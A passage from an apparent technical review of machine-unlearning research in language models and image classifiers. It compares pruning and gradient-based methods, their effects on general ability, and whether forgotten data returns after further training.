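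The methods' effects on general knowledge differed more in the larger model. SimNPO lowered that model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data removed, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. But low precision does not always cause such damage. For email addresses in the same model, MemFlex had a precision of 0.500 but matched OracleGrad's answer accuracy on both sets and its 1.5-point loss on MMLU.

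#### Whether the data came back

Boglioni and colleagues then trained the edited models on other memorized profiles that belonged to neither set. They asked the models for each of 100 forgotten email addresses up to 200 times and counted how many addresses appeared at least once. Many reappeared after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, some after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad.

The further training did not include the forgotten profiles, and it changed only adapters in the last two layers, where nobody had planted any data. Any recovered information therefore either survived the unlearning or was guessed. Guessing is a real possibility for email addresses, especially with 200 attempts, because they often resemble a person's name. A stronger attack could train the earlier layers or use related data.

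The advantage did not extend to phone numbers or driver's license numbers, for which SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted the attack equally well. With MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. Precise editing was therefore not necessary to pass this test, at least for numerical data. The larger model also leaked less overall, which Boglioni and colleagues say could be because their simple attack works less well at that size.

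OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective and training settings as well as its choice of weights. In the smaller model, the forget loss counted 300 times as much as the retain loss for SimNPO, but only five times as much for OracleGrad. OracleGrad also trained a much smaller share of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues do not report results for gradient difference on an equally large random set of weights, or on all the weights. Without those controls, we cannot tell how much of OracleGrad's advantage came from knowing the right location.

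### Why the planted tests point in different directions

Lee and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work, while Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Both could be right, because their experiments differ in several ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the forget set was planted | Whole value vectors, 10% of the total | Single weights in many matrices, 15% of those eligible |
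| Where the model learned the retain set | All weights, including the target region | Weights not used by the forget set |
| How it learned the forget set | Fine-tuning after it had learned the retain set | Continued pretraining on mixed data |
| Comparison | The same objective in two regions | Different methods with different settings |
| Test after further training | None | Yes |

The difference in how the two experiments treat the retain set may matter most. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the retained authors' details could be anywhere, including the target region, so training the target region put them at as much risk as training the other region. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiment, the right mask guaranteed that the edit would not touch the weights assigned to the retained profiles. Knowing the location is much more likely to help in the second case, because the forget weights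 are also selective by design.

The two studies also measured success differently. Boglioni and colleagues' test of forgetting is more demanding, though Lee and colleagues' experiment has the better control. An edit elsewhere in the network can cancel a planted answer well enough to earn a good trade-off score, but further training may later disturb that cancellation and bring the answer back. If so, training the right weights could produce more lasting forgetting even if it has no immediate advantage. To test this, researchers would need to train the right region and a random region of equal size with the same objective and settings, then apply the same further training in both cases.

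### How planted knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge

Planting forces a model to learn in a small set of weights that it might not otherwise have used. Boglioni and colleagues found that neither of their models memorized the personal data reliably with 1% or 2% of the eligible weights per group. At 5%, the models memorized enough to build the test, but less than with unrestricted training. Lee and colleagues chose 10% because it let the model learn the forget set about as well as training all the weights. These results suggest that ordinary training would use more weights than planting does.

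Concentrated knowledge also seems easier to find. When Chang and colleagues planted knowledge in 1% of the value vectors in Pythia 6.9B, integrated gradients found 12.8% of those vectors. When they planted it in only 0.1%, the method found 29.3%. In each case, the method selected as many vectors as they had planted. If ordinary knowledge is more spread out than planted knowledge, these tests overestimate how well the scores will locate ordinary knowledge.

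How well these methods remove memorized text also depends on the kind of text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on children's stories. In one version of the training data, 100 of the stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, the 100 repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. The researchers then tried to remove the memorized text by deleting neurons that pruning or integrated gradients had identified. Integrated gradients worked very well on the random strings but less well on the ordinary stories. Both methods damaged the model more when removing the stories. A driver's license number is more like a random string, whereas a biography shares its words and grammar with much of what the model has to keep. Success with planted numbers may therefore not carry over to prose or to a subject such as virology.

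Deleting the neurons that store repeated text may harm a model's performance on other text, even when their location is known. Ghosal and colleagues also trained models in which repeated stories could change only one group of neurons and all other stories could change only another. Deleting the first group still raised the loss on new stories, and the increase grew as training went on. The two groups had adapted to each other, so the rest of the network depended on neurons that had learned only from the repeated stories.

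*CLUE* raises another objection to TOFU, with or without planting. The model must first be fine-tuned on the invented authors, and *CLUE* argues that this also changes the parts of the network that perform other tasks, which makes the results less credible. Lee and colleagues' second dataset, of invented personal records, has the same problem.

Most of these differences make planted knowledge easier to locate or remove than ordinary knowledge, so it is more surprising that knowing the right region made no difference in Lee and colleagues' tests. But random placement could hide a benefit of localization. Ordinary training may store facts about a subject in weights that already respond mainly to that subject, and editing those weights could spare other subjects. A randomly chosen region has no such connection to the facts planted in it, so these tests cannot measure that benefit.

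## Comparisons with gradient-based unlearning, before and after further training

Immediately after an edit, gradient-based unlearning often matches or beats pruning, especially in larger models. Further training can reverse the ranking, because much of what gradient-based methods seem to remove comes back. Chen and colleagues make the most direct comparison, because they applied both kinds of method to the same models and then trained the edited models further.

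### Forgetting, retained ability and cost

Chen and colleagues tested their method, Forget-Retain Pruning, at two strengths on Llama 3.2 models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. They compared it with selective pruning, which deletes whole hidden units, and with four gradient-based unlearning methods. The table gives results before further training, averaged over the removal of 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors.

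| Method | Extraction strength, forget set, 1B model | Model utility, 1B model | Extraction strength, forget set, 3B model | Model utility, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.199 | 0.120 | 0.384 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 0.584 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.487 | 0.082 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.561 | 0.054 | 0.664 |
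| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.486 | 0.187 | 0.589 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, stronger | 0.055 | 0.384 | 0.068 | 0.499 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, milder | 0.099 | 0.494 | 0.093 | 0.555 |

In the three-billion-parameter model, NPO and RMU came close to retraining on both measures, while the stronger pruning reduced the model's utility by about a quarter. In the smaller model, the milder pruning caused slightly more forgetting than NPO and kept about the same utility. The comparison may favor pruning, because Chen and colleagues tuned its strength on the smaller model but ran the other methods at a benchmark's default settings.

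Pruning takes much less compute than gradient-based unlearning, which repeats the forward and backward passes many times. Forget-Retain Pruning runs 400 short passages through the model to record activations and then sets weights to zero, with no training. Selective dampening needs gradients but is also fast, taking two minutes in the rocket test. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods on small image classifiers. Most took about 2.5 hours each, nearly as long as the three hours of original training, though some could have stopped much earlier.

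### How an update can suppress knowledge without removing it

Most gradient-based objectives specify only what the model should output, so training can cancel a stored answer instead of removing it, as in the earlier example with two value vectors. The answer can return if later training disturbs the cancellation.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this difference inside a Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters. They made it forget facts about celebrities that it had learned in ordinary pretraining. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation $h$ by the gradient of the answer's probability $P$:

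$$A = h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}.$$

A neuron with a positive value supports the answer, and one with a negative value opposes it. If unlearning removed the knowledge, positive influence should fall. Yang and colleagues instead found that, for most methods, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell. They call the neurons that come to oppose the answer "spurious unlearning neurons". These neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens a position reads from, which would fit an update that blocks access to a fact.

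This measurement has a weakness that Yang and colleagues do not discuss. If a model is choosing between two answers, a neuron's effect on $P$ equals its effect on the raw score times $P(1-P)$. That factor is 0.05 when $P$ is 0.95 and 0.22 when $P$ is 0.33. A neuron that lowered the raw score by the same amount before and after unlearning would therefore seem to become more than four times as negative, just because the model had become less confident. The influence of neurons that raise the score would also seem to grow, and Yang and colleagues were surprised to find that positive influence did increase after gradient difference.

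Their tests with further training do not depend on this score. They trained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. In a separate test, they trained each unlearned model on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. The table gives accuracies for the Llama model, which scored 89.2% on the retained facts before unlearning.

| Method | Retained facts, before further training | Forgotten facts, after training on a tenth of them | Forgotten facts, after training on instructions |
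|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| DPO | 81.5% | 31.6% | 15.3% |
| NPO | 77.6% | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 77.8% | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| SSIUU | 84.7% | 14.8% | 13.3% |

Each question had three options, and Yang and colleagues tested only the questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. Accuracy therefore started at zero, but guessing would score about 33%. Only gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU clearly exceeded that level, and only after training on some of the forgotten facts. The instruction results are no evidence that knowledge returned, particularly since each figure is the highest accuracy reached across several training settings.

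Yang and colleagues' own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference that discourages changes in the influence of neurons that oppose the answer. With this penalty, accuracy on the remaining forgotten facts rose only to 14.8%, compared with 48.1% for gradient difference alone. This is better evidence for their explanation than the influence scores are, because the penalty targets the supposed cause. On TOFU, after the same kind of test, the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones was 31.8% with the penalty and 45.4% without it. Both models started below 20%, so some forgotten material still came back even with the penalty.

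#### Results depend on the further training

The wording of the training text can matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the full names of some of TOFU's authors, then trained it either on other facts about those authors or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The questions about other authors' names restored more of the forgotten names. This held for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, a method that pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from its original ones.

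The unlearning may therefore have partly suppressed a way of answering one form of question. Consistent with this, rewording the forget set's questions in many ways before unlearning reduced the recovery. Yoon and colleagues also argue that topic seemed important in earlier work because models were trained for more steps on some texts than on others. When the number of steps was equal, most of the advantage of related text disappeared.

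Results can also differ between datasets. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a retrained model after the same further training. Every unlearned model regained less of a forgotten class of handwritten digits than the retrained model did, but regained more when the images were faces.

A badly damaged model may also appear to resist further training because it can no longer answer anything. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore check for damage on general text before they count low recovery as a success. In their eight-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU did little such damage, but accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by 27 percentage points after modest further training. Across 11 edited models, those whose Fisher-based scores had changed most on the forget text tended to recover more, with a correlation of 0.65.

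### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues studied recovery in image classifiers, where new learning is easier to rule out. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made it forget 500 unusual airplane photographs, chosen because networks rarely classify such pictures correctly without training on them. A network retrained without the photographs got slightly under half of them right, and several unlearning methods reached about the same accuracy.

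They then trained all the networks on the retained photographs only. The retrained network stayed near 50%, while several of the unlearned networks, including those edited with SCRUB, rose to nearly 100%. This training included none of the forgotten photographs, so information about them must have survived in the weights. A simple membership inference attack had not detected it, scoring 51.6% on the SCRUB network, where chance is 50%.

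Methods that moved the weights further from their original values generally recovered less. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance as

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_{\text{unlearned},i}-w_{\text{original},i})^2}.$$

The usual explanation is that further training takes small steps, so a model that starts far from its old weights is less likely to return to them. To test this, the researchers tried methods designed to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the network by training it on retained data. After one pass of repair, accuracy on the forgotten photographs was 43.5%, and further training raised it only to 61.1%.

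Adding noise uses no importance scores, so lasting forgetting does not require finding the right weights. But the noise also damages everything else, and repairing that damage requires the retained data, which makes the method rather like partial retraining. The most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment once, and one of their best methods lost its resistance on a larger network when they kept the same settings.

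Chen and colleagues show that a model's distance from the original can be a misleading sign of resistance to recovery. They added noise to the feed-forward weights of the language model Qwen2.5-14B until it was about as far from the original as a pruned version was. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Its distance suggested strong resistance, but there was little to recover because the model had forgotten almost nothing.

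Distance also depends heavily on the kind of edit. Pruning sets each selected weight to zero, while gradient-based unlearning usually makes tiny changes to many weights. In the one-billion-parameter TOFU model, the distance was 111.5 for the stronger pruning and 0.7 for NPO, so comparing the two distances mostly shows which model was pruned.

### The forget-retain alignment score

Chen and colleagues argue that what matters is which weights an edit changes. Let $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ be the typical size of a layer's input $j$ on the forget and retain sets. For a weight from input $j$ to output $i$, they define two importance scores,

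$$F_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j},\qquad R_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j},$$

with a tiny constant added to each denominator. If $D_{ij}$ is the squared change that unlearning made to the weight, the alignment score is

$$\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers are in exact proportion and 0 if they have no overlap. The score is therefore high when an edit concentrates on weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, and low in the opposite case. The score takes 25 seconds to calculate for the smaller Llama model, while the shortest test with further training takes about half an hour.

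The reason to expect it to predict recovery comes from how layers learn. If a layer's output is $y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j$, the gradient for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}.$$

If $x_j=0$ on all the retained data, training on that data cannot change the weight on input $j$, so an edit to that weight will survive the training.

For example, take a layer with two inputs, one output and weights of 4 and 1. On a forget prompt both inputs are 1, so the output is 5. On a retained prompt the inputs are 0.1 and 1, so the output is 1.4. Two different edits reduce the output on the forget prompt to 1, and each moves the weights a distance of 4. Suppose further training then uses only the retained prompt and continues until the output on that prompt is 1.4 again.

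| Edit | Distance | Alignment score | Forget output after the edit | Forget output after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight from 4 to 0 | 4 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Second weight from 1 to −3 | 4 | −0.90 | 1 | 5.36 |

The first edit barely affects the retained prompt, so there is little to repair, and the first weight moves only a tenth as fast as the second. The second edit lowers the retained output to −2.6. Repairing that damage brings the second weight back to 0.96, which also restores the forgotten output.

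Chen and colleagues point out that the argument is weaker if the further training includes forget data. In the example, training on the forget prompt would change both weights at the same rate and could restore the output of 5 even after the first edit. The argument also covers only the edited weights, and other weights might learn to produce the same answer. In matrices that read the model's running representation, few inputs are likely to be completely inactive on ordinary text.

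#### How well the score predicts recovery

To test the score, Chen and colleagues trained 30 unlearned TOFU models on the forget and retain sets together and measured how much extraction strength rose. The rank correlation with this rise was −0.78 for the alignment score and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with a smaller rise. Without the models made by Forget-Retain Pruning, which uses the same importance scores, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

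The evidence for the score is weaker than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues also list each model's distance, alignment score and recovery. The listed distances reproduce their published correlations at both model sizes, but the listed alignment scores do not. The alignment scores give a correlation of about −0.6 at both sizes, instead of the published −0.92 and −0.72. Without Forget-Retain Pruning, they give about −0.3, instead of the published −0.85 and −0.71. Rounding seems too small to explain the differences.

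The score is also little help in choosing between gradient-based methods. In the smaller model, it ranked the four methods in exactly the wrong order. RMU had the highest average score and recovered the most, while NPO had the lowest and recovered the least. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates selective edits from diffuse ones much better than it ranks diffuse edits. The overall correlation may therefore mostly reflect that pruned models recovered less than trained ones, a difference that could have other causes.

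Replacing the importance scores with Fisher information reversed the result on the smaller model. The correlation became +0.57, so edits that lined up better with the Fisher scores recovered more. This may be because gradient-based unlearning changes the weights with large gradients, which also have high Fisher scores. The result does not support the idea that Fisher scores identify the best weights for lasting forgetting, though Chen and colleagues did not test selective dampening itself.

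### Forget-Retain Pruning after further training

Forget-Retain Pruning, the row-by-row ranking method from the first section, turns the same principle into an edit. Its score for each weight is

$$S_{ij}=\text{rank}(F_{ij})-\beta\,\text{rank}(R_{ij})+\lambda\,\text{rank}(|w_{ij}|),$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants that the user sets. The standard version deletes the top 3% of the feed-forward weights in each row.

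The results depend heavily on how weights are ranked. When Chen and colleagues instead deleted the 3% of weights with the largest product of size and activation ratio, model utility fell to zero. They explain that this mostly selected the largest weights, which the retained abilities also need. A weight can therefore be important to the forget set by their own definition and still be essential to other abilities.

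The next table shows what happened to the TOFU models after further training. "Both sets" means the forget and retain sets together.

| Method | Extraction strength after training on the retain set, 1B | Extraction strength after training on both sets, 1B | Utility after training on both sets, 1B | Extraction strength after training on both sets, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.597 | 0.082 |
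| Gradient difference | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.600 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.600 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.601 | 0.755 |
| Selective pruning | 0.171 | 0.237 | 0.520 | 0.443 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, stronger | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.463 | 0.147 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, milder | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.526 | 0.195 |

With the stronger pruning, the smaller model ended at 0.104, close to the retrained model's 0.071 and far below NPO's 0.331. But its starting utility was only 0.384, compared with 0.487 for NPO. The milder pruning is the more useful comparison because it started with about the same utility as NPO, 0.494, and still recovered less. In the larger model, neither pruning level matched NPO's starting utility. The milder pruning recovered less than NPO but started at 0.555, compared with NPO's 0.663.

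Further training also restored the gradient-based models' general performance. Even after gradient ascent had reduced the smaller model's utility to 0.199, training on both sets brought it back to 0.598. The pruned models recovered only part of their lost performance.

Chen and colleagues compared pruned and RMU models of similar utility and found that the pruned ones recovered between 1.9 and 4.9 times less. Forget-Retain Pruning also recovered less than half as much as selective pruning at about the same distance from the original model. This supports its choice of weights, although the Forget-Retain model also started with lower utility. They did not run a matched comparison with NPO, the method's closest gradient-based competitor on TOFU.

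Longer training on both sets brought most of the knowledge back. After ten passes through the data, extraction strength reached 0.999 with RMU, 0.820 with NPO and 0.752 with pruning. The retrained model, which was learning the facts for the first time, reached only 0.365. The pruned model learned them much faster, which suggests that pruning left a good deal of useful information in place.

#### Hazardous knowledge

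For WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where chance is 25%, Chen and colleagues trained the edited models further on retained data only.

| Model and method | Cybersecurity accuracy before further training | Cybersecurity accuracy after further training | MMLU before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 44.6% | 43.0% | 58.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 27.0% | 42.4% | 57.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, Forget-Retain Pruning | 34.4% | 37.6% | 53.3% |
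| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, gradient difference | 24.5% | 27.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Forget-Retain Pruning | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

The Zephyr results depend heavily on when the model is tested. Before further training, RMU had suppressed more of the target knowledge than pruning and preserved more general knowledge, but further training restored almost all of what RMU had suppressed. Pruning withstood further training better in both models, but in Qwen it lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, compared with less than one for RMU. Pruning also left cybersecurity accuracy well above chance.

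Gradient difference did better than pruning in Qwen. It reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, kept a higher MMLU score and regained only three points after further training. Chen and colleagues exclude this result from their ranking as degenerate, but do not explain why a model with an MMLU score of 72.6% counts as degenerate. The method is not dependable, since it ruined Zephyr, where MMLU fell to 25.5%. But the Qwen result is a counterexample to the idea that forgetting lasts only if the edit is selective, because its alignment score was close to zero.

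Gradient-based methods are also improving. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a component to representation-based unlearning that targets minor directions in the model's activations. Accuracy on the forget set was nearly identical with and without this component, but models unlearned with it regained less after further training on two datasets. Chen and colleagues did not compare pruning with methods designed to resist relearning, such as this one or SSIUU.

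### Gradient updates in the right layers

A gradient-based method can also be selective if it trains only some parts of the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested this on facts about which sport an athlete plays. The paper distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from later parts that extract it and turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations. In three language models, the probes' accuracy rose sharply from about the second to the seventh or eighth layer, so Guo and colleagues chose to train the feed-forward parts of those layers.

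They then made the models forget which athletes play basketball, changing only the chosen parts. For comparison, they trained parts chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster, gradient-based approximation of causal tracing) and at random. Because the training used one form of prompt, they also tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

| Parts that training could change | Basketball accuracy, original prompt | Basketball accuracy, multiple choice | MMLU |
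|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Parts chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

With attribution patching, the model seemed to have forgotten everything until the question was asked in another form. One would expect this if training had changed how the model reached the answer but left the fact in place. Training the lookup layers gave better results than training the whole model, but the gap was much smaller. Training random parts is a poor control here because the model barely forgot even on the original prompt, so those parts may have needed different training settings.

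In another experiment, Guo and colleagues edited models to give the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. They then trained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the others. When the edit had changed the lookup layers, about 20% of the original answers returned, which is no more than guessing among the three sports would give. When it had changed parts chosen by causal tracing, as many as 63% returned. The lookup layers had a clear advantage only over these parts, since an appendix describes training the whole model, or random parts of it, as "competitive" on this test.

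Probes gave some further support. After edits to parts chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, probes on the early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly. They were least accurate after edits to the lookup layers, partly because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose those layers. On a broader set of facts, no model regained more than 7% accuracy, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

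These results agree with the planted-data experiment, where training only the right weights led to the fewest leaked email addresses. They are less encouraging for importance scores. Guo and colleagues chose whole layers by studying what the model represents at each stage, while the methods that did badly chose parts by their effect on the output. Most scores in selective dampening and pruning measure either that effect or the size of an activation.

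## Evidence on how knowledge is stored

Pruning can remove much of a model's ability to predict code, but it also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Training randomly chosen weights to forget can work as well as training carefully chosen ones. A pruned model relearns lost facts faster than a model that never learned them. These results depend partly on how a network stores knowledge.

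### Three possible arrangements

Suppose a model knows virology and many other subjects. Its weights could hold the virology in three ways:

```
Dedicated:  virology -> weights A       other subjects -> weights B
Copied:     virology -> weights A, and again -> weights B
Shared:     virology and other subjects -> weights A and B together
```

| Test | Dedicated weights | Several copies | Shared weights |
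|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning the high-scoring weights | Removes virology and little else | Changes little until every copy is gone | Harms other subjects too |
| Training a random region to forget | Can block the answers but leaves the knowledge in place | Can block the answers but leaves copies elsewhere | Works about as well as training a chosen region |
| Further training after pruning | Restores virology no faster than first learning it | Restores it quickly if a copy survives | Restores it quickly, since repairing other subjects rebuilds the same weights |

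The random-region test is the least informative of the three. Lee and colleagues planted facts in known value vectors, but training other value vectors suppressed those facts about equally well. A model could also combine these arrangements, for example by keeping several copies of a fact in weights shared with other subjects.

Knowledge in shared weights may still be separable. Suppose a model with two weights, $w_1=3$ and $w_2=1$, answers a forget question with $w_1+w_2=4$ and a retain question with $w_1-w_2=2$.

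| Edit | Forget answer | Retain answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Delete $w_1$ | 1 | −1 |
| Delete $w_2$ | 3 | 3 |
| Lower both weights by 2 | 0 | 2 |

Deleting either weight changes both answers, but lowering both weights together removes only the unwanted answer. The unwanted knowledge corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed combination of changes to several weights, rather than to weights of its own. Selective dampening would not edit either weight, because each has the same Fisher score on both questions.

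### Memorized images

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers after giving 10% of the pictures a random wrong label. A network can reproduce such a label only by memorizing it. Earlier work had suggested that memorization happens in the last few layers.

To check, the researchers replaced one layer's weights in a fully trained network with that layer's weights from earlier in training. The networks had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels by the 30th pass through the data. But restoring a late layer's weights from before that point had little effect on the memorized labels.

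They then reset one layer to its random starting values and retrained that layer alone, using only correctly labeled pictures. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had learned, even though the new layer had never trained on the mislabeled pictures. The other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels. This may also explain why training on retained photographs alone brought back forgotten ones in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment.

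This result fits the idea of several copies, but it doesn't show that each layer had one, because a layer that held none of the memorized labels would give the same result. The test is also uninformative when the network doesn't recover the memorized labels after retraining, because the retrained layer may have reached a different solution. In one layer of a network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% during retraining and then fell below 10%.

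The results were different for smaller parts of the network. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled pictures, Maini and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time until the network changed its answer. At each step they chose the neuron whose removal should most increase the loss on that picture while keeping the loss low on other pictures. In convolutional layers, a "neuron" means a whole channel, a group of units that detects the same feature across the image. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 deletions for a mislabeled picture, whose label the network had memorized, and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. The deletions for mislabeled pictures also did less harm to performance on the rest of the training set. The chosen neurons were spread over several layers, in much the same pattern for both kinds of picture.

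Maini and colleagues conclude that a few scattered neurons hold each memorized label. That would be a reason to prefer methods that score individual neurons over methods that select layers. But the number of neurons may be low partly because these answers are easy to change. A mislabeled picture of a dog still has all the features of a dog, and these will count against the memorized answer, "truck", in much of the network. Removing a few of the neurons that support "truck" may be enough to change the answer, even if many others still support it. Maini and colleagues did not retrain the networks after these deletions to see whether the labels returned.

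Wrong labels are an extreme case of memorization, but a network may also have to memorize correctly labeled pictures if they are unusual enough. When the researchers repeated the layer tests with such pictures, they could reset every layer and retrain it on typical pictures alone without the network losing the memorized ones.

### Concept vectors in language models

Some value vectors in language models seem to relate to a single concept. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for these vectors by multiplying each value vector by the matrix that converts the model's final representation into token scores. The result shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. For one vector in Llama 2 7B, the top tokens included "Harry", "Hog", "Row" and "wand".

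They searched 352,256 value vectors in each of two models. GPT-4 rated how clearly each vector's top tokens expressed one concept, and they checked the best candidates by hand. To test whether a vector mattered, they added random noise to it and asked the model about its concept and five others. They kept the vector only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept much more than the answers about the others. This left 285 concept vectors, 105 in Llama and 180 in OLMo 7B.

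They then tried to make the models forget these concepts. The table gives results for Llama. The overlap compares the vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning, and the answer scores measure how closely the wording matches the original model's answers. For both, 1 means no change. MEMIT is a fact-editing method that changes several feed-forward layers. Needle, which serves as an ideal case, adds noise to the known concept vector and then trains only that vector with gradient ascent.

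| Method | Overlap in top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

The gradient-based methods changed the answers about the concept much more than Needle did, but barely changed the concept vectors. This supports the view that they suppress knowledge instead of removing it. The evidence is not conclusive, because these methods spread tiny changes over billions of weights, so almost any single vector would look unchanged. They may also have altered other weights that hold the concept.

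Needle changed one vector, less than 0.001% of the model, and roughly halved the score on questions about the concept. Damaging a random concept vector barely affected those answers. A single vector can therefore strongly affect what the model answers about a concept, which fits the idea that models store concepts in dedicated weights. But the model still gave many of its original answers, so Hong and colleagues think other weights probably hold information about the concept too.

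Needle also changed the answers about other concepts almost as much, lowering their score from 1 to 0.534. Some of this drop may be harmless, since a correct answer in new words loses points. The extra training of the vector may also have done damage that the noise alone did not. Needle did better in a further test on ten concepts with a range of settings, keeping the score on other concepts between 0.7 and 0.8. Adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a model's restrictions, did not raise the score on the forgotten concept above 0.05.

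Hong and colleagues also measured how strongly such prompts activate the concept vectors. Without them, the average activation was 2.50 in the original model and 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference. Two specially written prompts raised it to 3.07 and 3.14 in the unlearned model, which Hong and colleagues interpret as undoing the suppression. But the same prompts also raised it to 3.34 and 3.58 in the original model, where nothing had been suppressed, so the rise may be a general effect of the prompts. Asking in a less widely used language lowered the activations in every model.

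The main limit on this evidence is that Hong and colleagues deliberately chose concepts with a clear, influential vector of their own. Their results show that some concepts have such a vector, but not how many do. A broad subject such as virology may not have one.

### Memorized text and loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for separate directions instead of separate weights. They used K-FAC, an approximation of the Fisher information that keeps many of the interactions the diagonal leaves out. For a weight matrix $W$, let $a$ be its inputs and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC needs only the averages of $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$. If $v_j$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of these two averages, meaning their independent patterns of variation, and $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$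 measure the strength of each pattern, then

$$W = \sum_{i,j}\,(u_i^\top W v_j)\;u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i\mu_j .$$

Each piece responds to one pattern of inputs and produces one pattern of outputs. A piece can involve every weight in the matrix, so a method that scores weights separately could not isolate it.

Merullo and colleagues expected memorized text to use weight directions with low average curvature. The loss on a memorized passage rises sharply when the relevant weights change, but each passage is sensitive in its own direction, so averaging over passages hides the effect. If one passage in 10,000 has a curvature of 100 in a direction that no other passage uses, the average there is only 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1, so shared computation stands out.

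The activations moderately supported this idea. In one layer of OLMo 2 7B, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. Both sets of directions responded clearly to both kinds of text, so the difference is one of degree.

In three of the model's 32 layers, the researchers then kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. The table shows how often the model could still complete memorized passages word for word. For comparison, Balanced Subnet uses a forget set of memorized text and a retain set to learn which individual weights to delete, and the singular-value edit removes the weakest directions of a matrix without using any data.

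| Edit | Passages from training data | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature pieces deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
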